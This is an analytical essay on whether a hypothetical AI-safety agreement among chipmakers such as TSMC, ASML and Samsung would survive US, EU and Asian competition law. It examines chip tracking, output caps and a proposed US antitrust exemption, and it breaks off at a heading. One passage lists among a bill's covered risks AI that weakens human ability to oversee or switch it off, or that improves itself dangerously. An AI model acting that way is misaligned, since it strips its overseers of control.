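# Bringing TSMC, ASML, Samsung and other non-US chip firms into AI safety agreements under several competition laws

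## The chip firms and the agreement they might be asked to join

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications done at the same time. Developers use thousands of accelerators at a time to train a large model, and more to run it for users. Very few firms can make an accelerator, and none makes one alone. The work passes through companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI think working through these companies is the best way to slow its development, or at least to measure it.

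Companies that did this together would run into competition law (called antitrust law in the US), which prohibits abuse of market power and agreements that restrict competition. The US Congress can exempt an agreement from US law, but it cannot exempt TSMC from Taiwanese law, Samsung from Korean law or ASML from EU law. Whether a safety agreement among chip firms would be lawful therefore depends on several legal systems.

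### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia, a US company, designs the most widely used accelerators but has no factory to make them. It sends its designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry, meaning a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, one layer at a time. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the finest layers, which print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. A different machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film before each exposure and develops the film afterwards. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, leads the market for these coating machines and also sells equipment for etching and for laying down new material. Japanese firms are also strong in materials, with Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco supplying wafers and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supplying the light-sensitive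 film.

A processor this fast would sit idle if it had to wait for data, so it works next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last difficult step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory stacks into one unit, and TSMC does most of that as well. Besides making memory, Samsung runs a foundry that competes with TSMC but is far behind it.

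Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A single firm with the whole market gives 10,000, and ten equal firms give 1,000. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reported that SK Hynix took 50% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounding brings the total to 101). The squares are 2,500, 1,089 and 324, so the index is about 3,900. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.6, which means the HBM market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 firms of equal size.

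The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to the whole AI supply chain and found that concentration rises steeply from the finished models to the chips. Usage of leading AI models scores only about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. The table shows the steps in between. The foundry row uses revenue shares from *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), a quarterly count by the market-research firm TrendForce. The memory row uses Jie's figures, and the other rows use Akimitsu's, mostly for 2025.

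| Step | Main firms | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Chipmaking equipment overall | Five firms, among them ASML and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for the five | no figure |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | 90% for the five | no figure |
| Foundry work of all kinds | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | about 5,350 |
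| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50% | about 3,900 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia (US) | 86% | at least 7,400 |

The foundry row understates TSMC's position in AI because it includes simple chips for televisions and cars. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of production of the most advanced processors at 92%. The Nvidia row may overstate Nvidia's position. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power in November at about three-fifths, with AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei as its rivals. The two Nvidia figures probably count different things, since Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres and a tally of computing power would include those. Even a three-fifths share would alone add 3,600 points to the index.

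The ranking of firms is least settled at the memory step. SK Hynix had a share of about 57% in the 2025 data that Akimitsu used. By October 2026, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from regional export statistics. The leader may change, but the same three firms still make the memory.

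Akimitsu concludes that antitrust "cannot reach" the most concentrated layers because they lie in foreign or state hands. That fairly describes how little a US agency can do to break up ASML, but it does not apply to an agreement among the firms. Each firm has a competition authority at home, and past chip cartels also drew penalties from authorities abroad.

### Why safety proposals start at the factory

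The most developed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

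Nobody can enforce a rule like that without knowing where the chips are, and finding them after the sale is hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it could attribute 1.1 million to China as a country, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Looking for data centres instead does not solve the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a covert data centre may be difficult to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one large one.

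Nearly all new chips come from a handful of plants. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judged that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, as long as the supply chain stays this narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that the small number of factories and suppliers makes it feasible, in the worst case, to halt production altogether.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what an agreement could require of chip firms and grades how ready each measure is. Suppliers could start tracking shipments now, with no technical obstacle, but chips that prove their own location are much further off. Inspectors could visit factories to check that they make only approved designs, or no more than a fixed number of chips. The most drastic measure is a worldwide moratorium on producing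 new AI chips. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only two include a cap on production.

Almost all of this literature assumes that governments act. Scher and colleagues write for a coalition of states, Barnett asks which abilities governments could lose, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial frictions out of their analysis. This assumption removes most of the competition-law problem, because when a state orders its chip firms to stop selling to someone, as with export controls, the firms are obeying a rule, not making an agreement with each other.

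But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Firms might act before governments do, or a government might prefer to encourage them rather than order them to act. Encouragement seems more likely in Washington, where the Schiff-Banks bill of July 2026 would create an exemption from US antitrust law. In either case, the legal question changes completely because the firms would be acting under their own agreement. The narrow supply chain that makes the safety plans workable then becomes a legal problem, because six or seven firms can strike a bargain that no customer can escape, whether they want to prevent a disaster or raise prices.

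### What competition law forbids

Most competition laws contain a ban on agreements that restrict competition and a separate ban on certain conduct by a single powerful firm. In the United States these are sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. In the EU they are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have statutes along similar lines. (Merger control, the original home of the concentration index, is a further branch and hardly matters here. No threshold on the index makes an agreement legal or illegal.)

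An agreement need not be a contract, and an informal understanding reached over dinner is enough. Firms that each decide independently to do the same thing have not made an agreement. If TSMC decided on its own to turn away customers who fail a safety test, the ban on agreements would not apply, but TSMC would still have to consider the rules on single-firm conduct, which in the EU prohibit abuse of a dominant position. A dominant firm may break these rules by using its position to shut others out, though dominance itself is lawful. Refusing to supply something that customers cannot get elsewhere is sometimes an abuse.

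Competition authorities are most suspicious of agreements between competitors. They are less concerned about agreements between a supplier and its customer, who normally have opposite interests over price.

US courts sort agreements into two groups. Price fixing, dividing up customers or territories, and plain limits on output are illegal "per se", or automatically. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court will not consider evidence that the price was fair or the limit sensible. Courts judge all other agreements under the "rule of reason", where the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants may then answer that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

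A safety agreement fits badly into that scheme, because even the rule of reason weighs only effects on competition. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, on the ground that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. Without examining whether it does, the Supreme Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a defendant could not argue that competition itself is dangerous. Chip firms that agreed to sell less because selling more might end in catastrophe would be making a very similar argument.

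Public authorities and private parties can both enforce competition law. The US Department of Justice can bring criminal charges over cartels, with prison terms of up to ten years for individuals, and the European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $40 billion, so the maximum EU fine would be around $16 billion if revenue stayed at that level for a year. Private parties can sue for their losses, and in the United States a successful plaintiff collects three times the damage. An authority's decision to leave an agreement alone therefore protects the firms only partly, because customers can still sue.

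### The sample agreement

The details of an agreement decide most competition cases, so a comparison of several countries' laws needs one fixed text. The sample agreement below is invented. None of the companies has proposed it, and their names appear only because they hold the relevant positions in the supply chain. The parties are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML, Tokyo Electron, Nvidia and two US AI developers. They agree on four terms:

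- Term A: they share information about suspicious orders, such as a large order from a buyer with no known data centre.
- Term B: they fit a common location-checking feature to all AI chips.
- Term C: they refuse to supply any buyer who rejects an outside safety evaluation.
- Term D: they keep the yearly output of AI accelerators under a ceiling.

Only some of these parties compete with each other. Samsung and SK Hynix are rivals in memory, Samsung and TSMC in foundry work, and the two developers in AI models. On the figures above, Samsung and SK Hynix together have 83% of HBM revenue, and Samsung and TSMC together have 78% of foundry revenue. Most of the other relationships are between suppliers and customers. Micron, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei are not parties.

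Legal risk rises from A to D because each term takes away more of what competition is supposed to give the customer.

Sharing information about suspicious orders (term A) leaves every firm free to choose what it sells and to whom. But a report that names a buyer, a quantity and a price also reveals a firm's business to its rivals, and firms that can see each other's orders find it easier to keep prices up without discussing them. This worry is greatest in memory, because the same three firms also dominate ordinary DRAM. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reported third-quarter shares of 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK Hynix and 20.6% for Micron. The firms could remove much of this risk by sending their reports to an independent body that strips out prices and passes on only the warning.

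The common location check (term B) is a technical standard. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which servers at known places send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay shows how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together narrow the area down. A thief who extracts the key can let another device answer in the chip's place, so the feature needs tamper-proof hardware. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason and often approve of them, but they object when incumbents use a standard to keep others out. In 1980 makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court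 refused them immunity from antitrust law. AMD or Huawei could make a similar complaint if the location check happened to suit Nvidia's chips and not theirs.

With the refusal to supply (term C), the parties start to decide who may take part in the market, which lawyers call a group boycott. US courts do not automatically condemn every boycott, but they have tended to when the boycotting firms control something the excluded firm needs to compete. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging looks like such a case. Including the two AI developers increases the legal risk, because the buyers most likely to be refused are other AI developers, and a court would see two firms helping to cut off their rivals' supplies. Much would depend on who runs the evaluation and whether the two developers also have to pass it.

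The ceiling on output (term D) is a typical cartel restriction. Fewer accelerators for the same number of buyers means higher prices, and the extra money goes to the firms that agreed on the ceiling. Any limit below current capacity would probably cut deliveries at once, because TrendForce reported that TSMC's most heavily used advanced production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Someone would also have to divide the permitted output among customers, which is a second automatic offence. The firms could argue that their purpose sets them apart from an ordinary cartel, and a court might hesitate to treat them as criminals, but after *Professional Engineers* no careful lawyer would advise them to count on it. Safety papers also propose the ceiling less often than any of the other three terms. A coalition that dropped it would lose most of its exposure to criminal charges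 and keep the tracking measures that most of the proposals share.

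## What a US exemption would cover

Congress could make all four terms of the sample agreement lawful in the United States, but the exemption it is now considering is much narrower. Its drafters had American AI developers in mind, so a foreign chip firm has to work out from the wording how much of it applies to making and selling chips.

### How the exemption became a live question

US developers have complained for years that antitrust law keeps them from cooperating on safety. Their usual example is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, the developer Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories collecting more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each developer sees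 only part of such a campaign, so they would do better to share what they find. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

That testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article by people who had drafted an exemption at the Law Reform Institute the year before. They argue that the existing ways to get assurance that a collaboration is legal are too slow or too formal. An opinion from either federal antitrust agency, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), often takes months. The statute on joint ventures suits formal contracts better than a quick call between researchers, and some of its benefits depend on how a foreign firm's home country treats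 US firms. In late 2024, both agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The Schiff-Banks bill copies the approach and some of the definitions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they warn each other about cyberattacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to such warnings, but companies stayed nervous because the announcement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed the exemption 20 months later.

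Representative Bob Latta offered a first version in June 2026 as an amendment to a larger House bill. On 23 July, he and Representative George Whitesides introduced the full bill in the House, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate. Some senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year. It seems not to have survived the negotiations.

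In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Trump administration officials dismissed the idea of an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Two days after Amodei's call, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

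On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* as built almost entirely from public statements, with no leaked emails. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. They say subscribers are paying for products that improve more slowly than they would under competition, and they want triple damages. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

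An allegation is not proof, and a court may well find that a few public statements do not amount to an agreement. The chip firms in the sample agreement could not use that defence because they would have signed a document, and their customers could reuse almost all of the rest of the complaint.

The bill has made little visible progress. Both versions went to the judiciary committees on the day they were introduced. In late August the tracking site FastDemocracy still listed that referral as the House bill's last action (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026), and there is no sign of a vote since. Unless the bill passes, alone or as part of a larger one, it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Attention has also shifted to bills that would put the government in charge. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones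 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, including one from Schiff himself that would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If the exemption comes back in the next Congress, its sponsors will probably start from the July text.

### What the bill protects

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins by defining six "covered" risks. In plainer words they are:

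1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils, trains or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. Covert development counts expressly.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
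4. AI substantially weakens the ability of its developers, its users or a government to oversee it, contain it or switch it off.
5. AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

This list is broad enough to include loss of control and self-improvement, the fears about superintelligence behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and it gives them equal standing with Chinese espionage. Every item describes something AI might do or people might do with it, and none mentions chips. But covert development needs accelerators, so a diverted shipment is clearly connected to the first risk.

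The bill then protects two kinds of conduct. The first is providing or exchanging "information or assistance" about a covered risk, in good faith and solely to deal with that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. A recipient keeps its protection only if it uses what it receives for that purpose and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. At a chipmaker, those controls would keep warnings about customers away from the people who set prices and allocate production.

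Second, and more surprisingly for an antitrust exemption, firms could "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This would legalise the sort of pact that the *Buist* plaintiffs describe, and the coordinated pause that Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thought antitrust law might prevent. The firms would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

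The firms can start as soon as they give notice, because the department does not have to answer and there is no waiting period. But they would not learn whether the exemption protects them unless someone sued and a court decided. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a plaintiff can still bring a case, and the firm must then prove, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing the risk. The bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes.

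Chip firms would find it harder than developers to show that their purpose was safety. A developer that delays a model usually loses revenue, so its safety motive is easy to believe, but a chipmaker may well profit from limiting supply. Although the test is about purpose rather than effect, a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for managers' emails about margins as evidence that profit was the purpose.

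Even if a firm proves its case, the Attorney General can still obtain an injunction by showing that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. The likely argument against a limit on chips is that if TSMC and Nvidia supply fewer chips, Huawei will sell more accelerators and China will gain ground, which would worsen the first risk on the list. If a court accepted this argument, which is uncertain, it would order the firms to stop, but they would owe no damages for the period before the order as long as their defence held.

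The drafting has moved in the firms' favour since June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Latta's first version, the Attorney General or the FTC could remove the immunity by determining that the firms were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the July bill, the Attorney General has to show a court that risks would rise, unless the firms fail to prove their own case. The June wording also protected only exchanges of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies", while the July wording protects the agreements themselves. The firms originally had to notify the FTC as well.

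### Who may use it, and which laws it lifts

The bill's operative text does not limit its protection to US companies. It protects any "non-Federal entity", a term it takes from the 2015 cybersecurity law. Its sponsors, however, present it as a measure for US companies. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff describes it as a way for US developers to counter foreign espionage, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks titled its announcement *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

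That law's definitions are in title 6 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Definitions* (2020). A non-Federal entity is any private entity, or a state, tribal or local government. A private entity is any person, corporation or other commercial or non-profit body. It does not have to be American or do business in the United States. The bill also sets no condition on how the firm's home country treats US companies. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all appear to qualify.

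The definition makes one exception, for a "foreign power". The term comes from the law on foreign intelligence surveillance, and the text on GovInfo includes foreign governments and any entity that a foreign government directs and controls. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board. A minority shareholder with one director has influence but does not ordinarily direct and control a company, so TSMC should not count as a foreign power. The same reasoning applies to Samsung and SK Hynix, in which South Korea's public pension fund holds similar minority stakes.

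The exception could also cause problems in less obvious cases. Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, bought JSR, a supplier of light-sensitive film, outright in 2024. A coalition that wanted to add JSR would need evidence that its managers run it independently. A foreign government agency is itself a foreign power. If the UK's AI Security Institute did the outside evaluations under term C, or a Dutch ministry collected the reports under term A, the exemption would not protect that body, and a plaintiff might argue that the arrangement was no longer one between non-Federal entities. The exception could also complicate the use of foreign compulsion, the defence that a foreign state required the conduct. A firmer order from Taiwan for TSMC to take part would strengthen that defence, but it would also give a plaintiff more evidence of government direction. One order on one subject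 probably would not turn TSMC into an arm of the state.

Foreign firms can therefore use the exemption, but it relieves them only from American law. The bill lifts "the antitrust laws", and the U.S. Code definition it borrows has three parts: the federal statutes listed in the Clayton Act, including the Sherman Act; the ban on unfair methods of competition that the FTC enforces; and state antitrust law, so far as it is consistent with the federal rules. The bill adds that a state law counts as consistent unless it conflicts, apparently so that plaintiffs cannot avoid the exemption by suing under a stricter state statute. The definition does not include Article 101 of the EU treaty or any law from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

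A smaller problem with borrowing definitions from the 2015 law is that the law is temporary. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap keeps its protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend them to 2035. If the law lapsed, a court would probably still read the borrowed definitions as they stood, but a cautious foreign firm would ask the sponsors to write them out in full.

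### The four terms under the bill

Warnings about suspicious orders (term A) match the bill's exemption best. If a buyer with no known data centre asks for 20,000 accelerators, the order may be a front for covert development in China, and telling the other suppliers is an exchange of information about a covered risk. The buyer may instead be a start-up that has not rented its space yet, but an honest suspicion that turns out to be wrong should still qualify, because the bill protects "identifying" and "investigating" risks. The bill excludes prices and costs, so the warnings would have to omit them. The 2015 law also excludes customer lists and plans for future competition. The new bill drops both exclusions, which helps because a warning about a buyer has to name a customer.

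The bill would cover less of the common location check (term B). Engineers from Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung could design it together, because joint design counts as assistance in the form of hardware and staff. But term B also requires every firm to promise to fit the feature to every chip, and a promise about a firm's own products is neither information nor assistance. The clause on limiting AI might cover a feature that disables a chip in a forbidden place, because that limits the "use" of AI, but a feature that only reports the chip's location doesn't limit AI. The promise would therefore probably have to pass the rule of reason like any other technical standard.

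Whether the exemption would cover a refusal to supply buyers who reject a safety evaluation (term C) depends on two oddities in the bill's drafting. First, the bill states that its protection for information and assistance does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation or boycotts, but it does not state this for the clause on delaying or limiting AI. The sponsors' summary, however, lists boycotts without qualification among the things that stay illegal. Second, the same clause covers the development, training and use of AI but does not mention making or selling chips.

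A lawyer for the chip firms would argue that the clause's wording covers a refusal to sell accelerators. A developer cannot train a large model without them, so refusing to sell them is a way of "otherwise limiting" training. Nothing in the clause requires the firms to limit only their own AI. And when Congress bars boycotts in one clause but not in the next, courts normally assume that the omission was deliberate.

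The reply would begin with the rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, which the Supreme Court called well settled in *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979). The drafters mentioned hardware when they defined assistance, so they could have mentioned it here too. Their list of activities, from development to release, describes what an AI developer does, and the natural reading is that developers may agree to hold back their own systems. The notice must also name a specific risk, and a buyer's refusal to be evaluated is hardly specific, since it might conceal a dangerous project or only a trade secret. The two developers would also have to prove that hurting their rivals was at most an insubstantial part of the purpose. The reply looks stronger, so this bill alone does not give a chip firm enough reason to sign term C.

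The ceiling on output (term D) is even further from the text. Term C at least concerns an identifiable developer and the model it might train, whereas a ceiling applies to every accelerator, including those meant for weather forecasting or drug research. The firms would struggle to name the specific risk prevented by not making each chip. Term D is also the most open to the objection that Huawei would fill the gap. If the defence failed, the firms would again face the per se rule.

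The agreement would fit the exemption's wording better if the two developers agreed to cap the size of their own training runs, which is plainly a limit on training. The chip firms could then report how many accelerators they had delivered to each developer, as information that helps to check the cap. This would probably qualify in full, but it would bind only the developers who sign, and the reason for working through the chip supply was to reach those who do not. Alternatively, Congress could add the manufacture and supply of AI chips to the clause on limits. The amendment would be short, but the sponsors would have to defend a much broader exemption than the one they have presented as a defence against espionage.

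### What the notice does abroad

The bill would keep the US government's copy of a notice fairly confidential. The Justice Department may use the notice only to decide on or pursue an injunction, and must withhold it from the public under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The department apparently could not pass the notice to the European Commission for use in a European case, because that is not a permitted purpose.

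The firms have copies too, and the bill places no duty of secrecy on them. Such a duty could not do much against a foreign investigation anyway. The European Commission can demand documents from companies, search their offices and fine those that answer incompletely. ASML would have no evident ground for withholding its copy. EU rules protect a firm's correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but a letter to a US government department is not legal advice, and drafts by American lawyers fall outside the rule. If the firm withheld the document, officials could still ask it to describe the agreement.

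Private claimants could seek a notice to Washington through the courts. Courts in EU countries can order a defendant in a competition case to disclose relevant evidence. European law gives absolute protection to confessions made in return for leniency and to settlement submissions, but not to such a notice. A US statute also lets federal judges order people in their district to produce evidence for use in a foreign proceeding. In the leading case, *Intel v. AMD* (2004), AMD wanted Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could order Intel to produce them but did not have to. AMD is not a party to the sample agreement, and it would be among the first to complain about an agreement that Nvidia had signed.

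A foreign authority reading the US notice would find a dated statement from the firms that they intend to restrict something together, with the scope spelled out. Investigators in an ordinary cartel case can spend years trying to prove that much. The notice would also give the safety reasons, and the firms could point out that cartels do not usually write to the government first, but this helps only where local law gives weight to good motives. Firms that expect the notice to become public might prefer to send the same description to the authorities in Brussels, Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo on the day they send it to Washington.

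## When a country's competition law reaches conduct abroad

Every jurisdiction that matters to the sample agreement claims extraterritorial reach, meaning it applies its competition law to conduct in other countries when that conduct harms competition at home. This gives the chip firms a reason to write to the competition authorities in Brussels, Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo.

Such a claim raises three questions: whether the law applies to the conduct, whether the authority can enforce it against a firm based abroad, and whether private claimants can sue. The answers often differ. A US court fined AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display panels, $500 million for its part in a cartel that met in Taiwan. Its American customer Motorola sued over the same cartel and lost almost all of its claim.

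Enforcement depends mainly on whether a firm has something in the authority's territory to search or seize, or at least a market there that it does not want to leave. Managers can sometimes stay out of reach, since Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, but the companies in the sample agreement cannot because they have major operations abroad. TSMC has a factory in Arizona and is building another in Dresden with European partners, Samsung makes chips in Texas, and ASML has large sites in South Korea and Taiwan as well as its Dutch headquarters. For these firms, the harder questions are whether each law applies and who can sue.

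### The American tests

The modern American rule comes from *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*, a case about production quotas. In 1931 aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada set up a Swiss company called Alliance, which gave each of them a quota. From 1936 a producer that exceeded its quota had to pay Alliance a royalty, and metal sold to the United States counted towards the total. A federal appeals court set out the original effects test, holding that the Sherman Act covers an agreement made abroad if the firms intended to affect US imports and did affect them. The ceiling on accelerators (term D) closely resembles the Alliance quotas, and a worldwide ceiling would almost certainly affect US imports.

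Congress narrowed the rule in 1982 with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA). According to *What Effects Are “Direct” Enough to Satisfy the FTAIA*, an analysis of later court decisions, Congress wanted to reassure small exporters who feared the Sherman Act and to replace the lower courts' varying standards. The FTAIA leaves import trade under the Sherman Act. It exempts all other foreign trade unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the business of a US exporter. The claim must also arise from that effect, so a plaintiff harmed by some other effect of the same cartel cannot recover under the Sherman Act.

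The Supreme Court relied on this last condition in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices worldwide, and buyers from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued them in an American court over vitamins bought outside the United States. The cartel had also raised American prices, but the justices assumed that the foreign buyers' losses were independent of that increase and rejected the claim. The buyers then argued in the lower court that their losses were connected to the American increase, because the cartel could not have kept American prices high if traders could have imported cheap vitamins. The lower court accepted that this might be true but required a closer causal link. Accelerators are at least as easy to ship as vitamins, so a foreign customer of the chip firms would probably try the same argument and lose.

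Cases over the display-panel cartel then tested the powers of both the government and private plaintiffs. From October 2001 to January 2006, representatives of six manufacturers held regular "Crystal Meetings" in Taiwan to set prices for LCD panels, the flat screens in monitors, laptops and phones. According to Judge McKeown's appeal ruling in *United States v. Hsiung* (2014), the members sold over $600 million of panels to the United States. A jury convicted AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two executives, who each received three years in prison.

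The defendants argued that most of the panels had gone to buyers in other countries, and that a court should judge an agreement made abroad under the milder rule of reason. McKeown rejected both arguments. Panels sold to customers in the United States were import trade, so the FTAIA did not protect those sales, and price fixing is illegal per se wherever the firms agree on it. She also allowed the trial court to base AU Optronics' fine on all the members' combined gains, so a firm with a small role in a large agreement could be fined on the basis of what every member gained.

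Her amended opinion, issued in January 2015, held that panels built into finished products abroad would have been enough for a conviction, a question her first opinion had left open. Panels made up 70–80% of the cost of a monitor, so a higher panel price almost directly raised the price Americans paid.

Only about 1% of the panels in Motorola's claim went straight to Motorola in the United States. Its foreign subsidiaries bought another 42% and put them into phones that Motorola then imported, and the remaining 57% went into phones sold abroad. In *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp*, Judge Posner (2014) allowed a claim only for the 1%. He was willing to assume that the 42% had a direct effect on American commerce, but the subsidiaries were the ones that had overpaid, and they had done so abroad. Motorola argued that it had set the prices and quantities from the United States. Posner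 answered that a company cannot set up separate subsidiaries under foreign law and then ignore the separation when it wants triple damages.

Posner also relied on a 1977 Supreme Court rule that only a cartel's direct buyers can claim damages under federal law. (Many states allow indirect buyers to sue under their own laws.) But he left the government free to prosecute or seek an injunction over the same panels if it could show the required effect. Foley & Lardner's *International Cartel Sales to Global Supply Chains Raise U.S. Antitrust Issues* lists South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Belgium among the governments that sent the court their views. A commentator whom Posner quotes at length said that no country had objected to the criminal prosecutions. The worry was about private plaintiffs, who have no diplomatic reasons to hold back. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Motorola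 Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp.* (2015).

Courts still disagree about what "direct" means. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states requires the effect to follow as an immediate consequence of the conduct. The appeals courts in Chicago and New York require a reasonably close causal connection. When a component passes through one or two factories before reaching an American buyer, the Chicago and New York test is easier to meet than the California one.

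### The European tests

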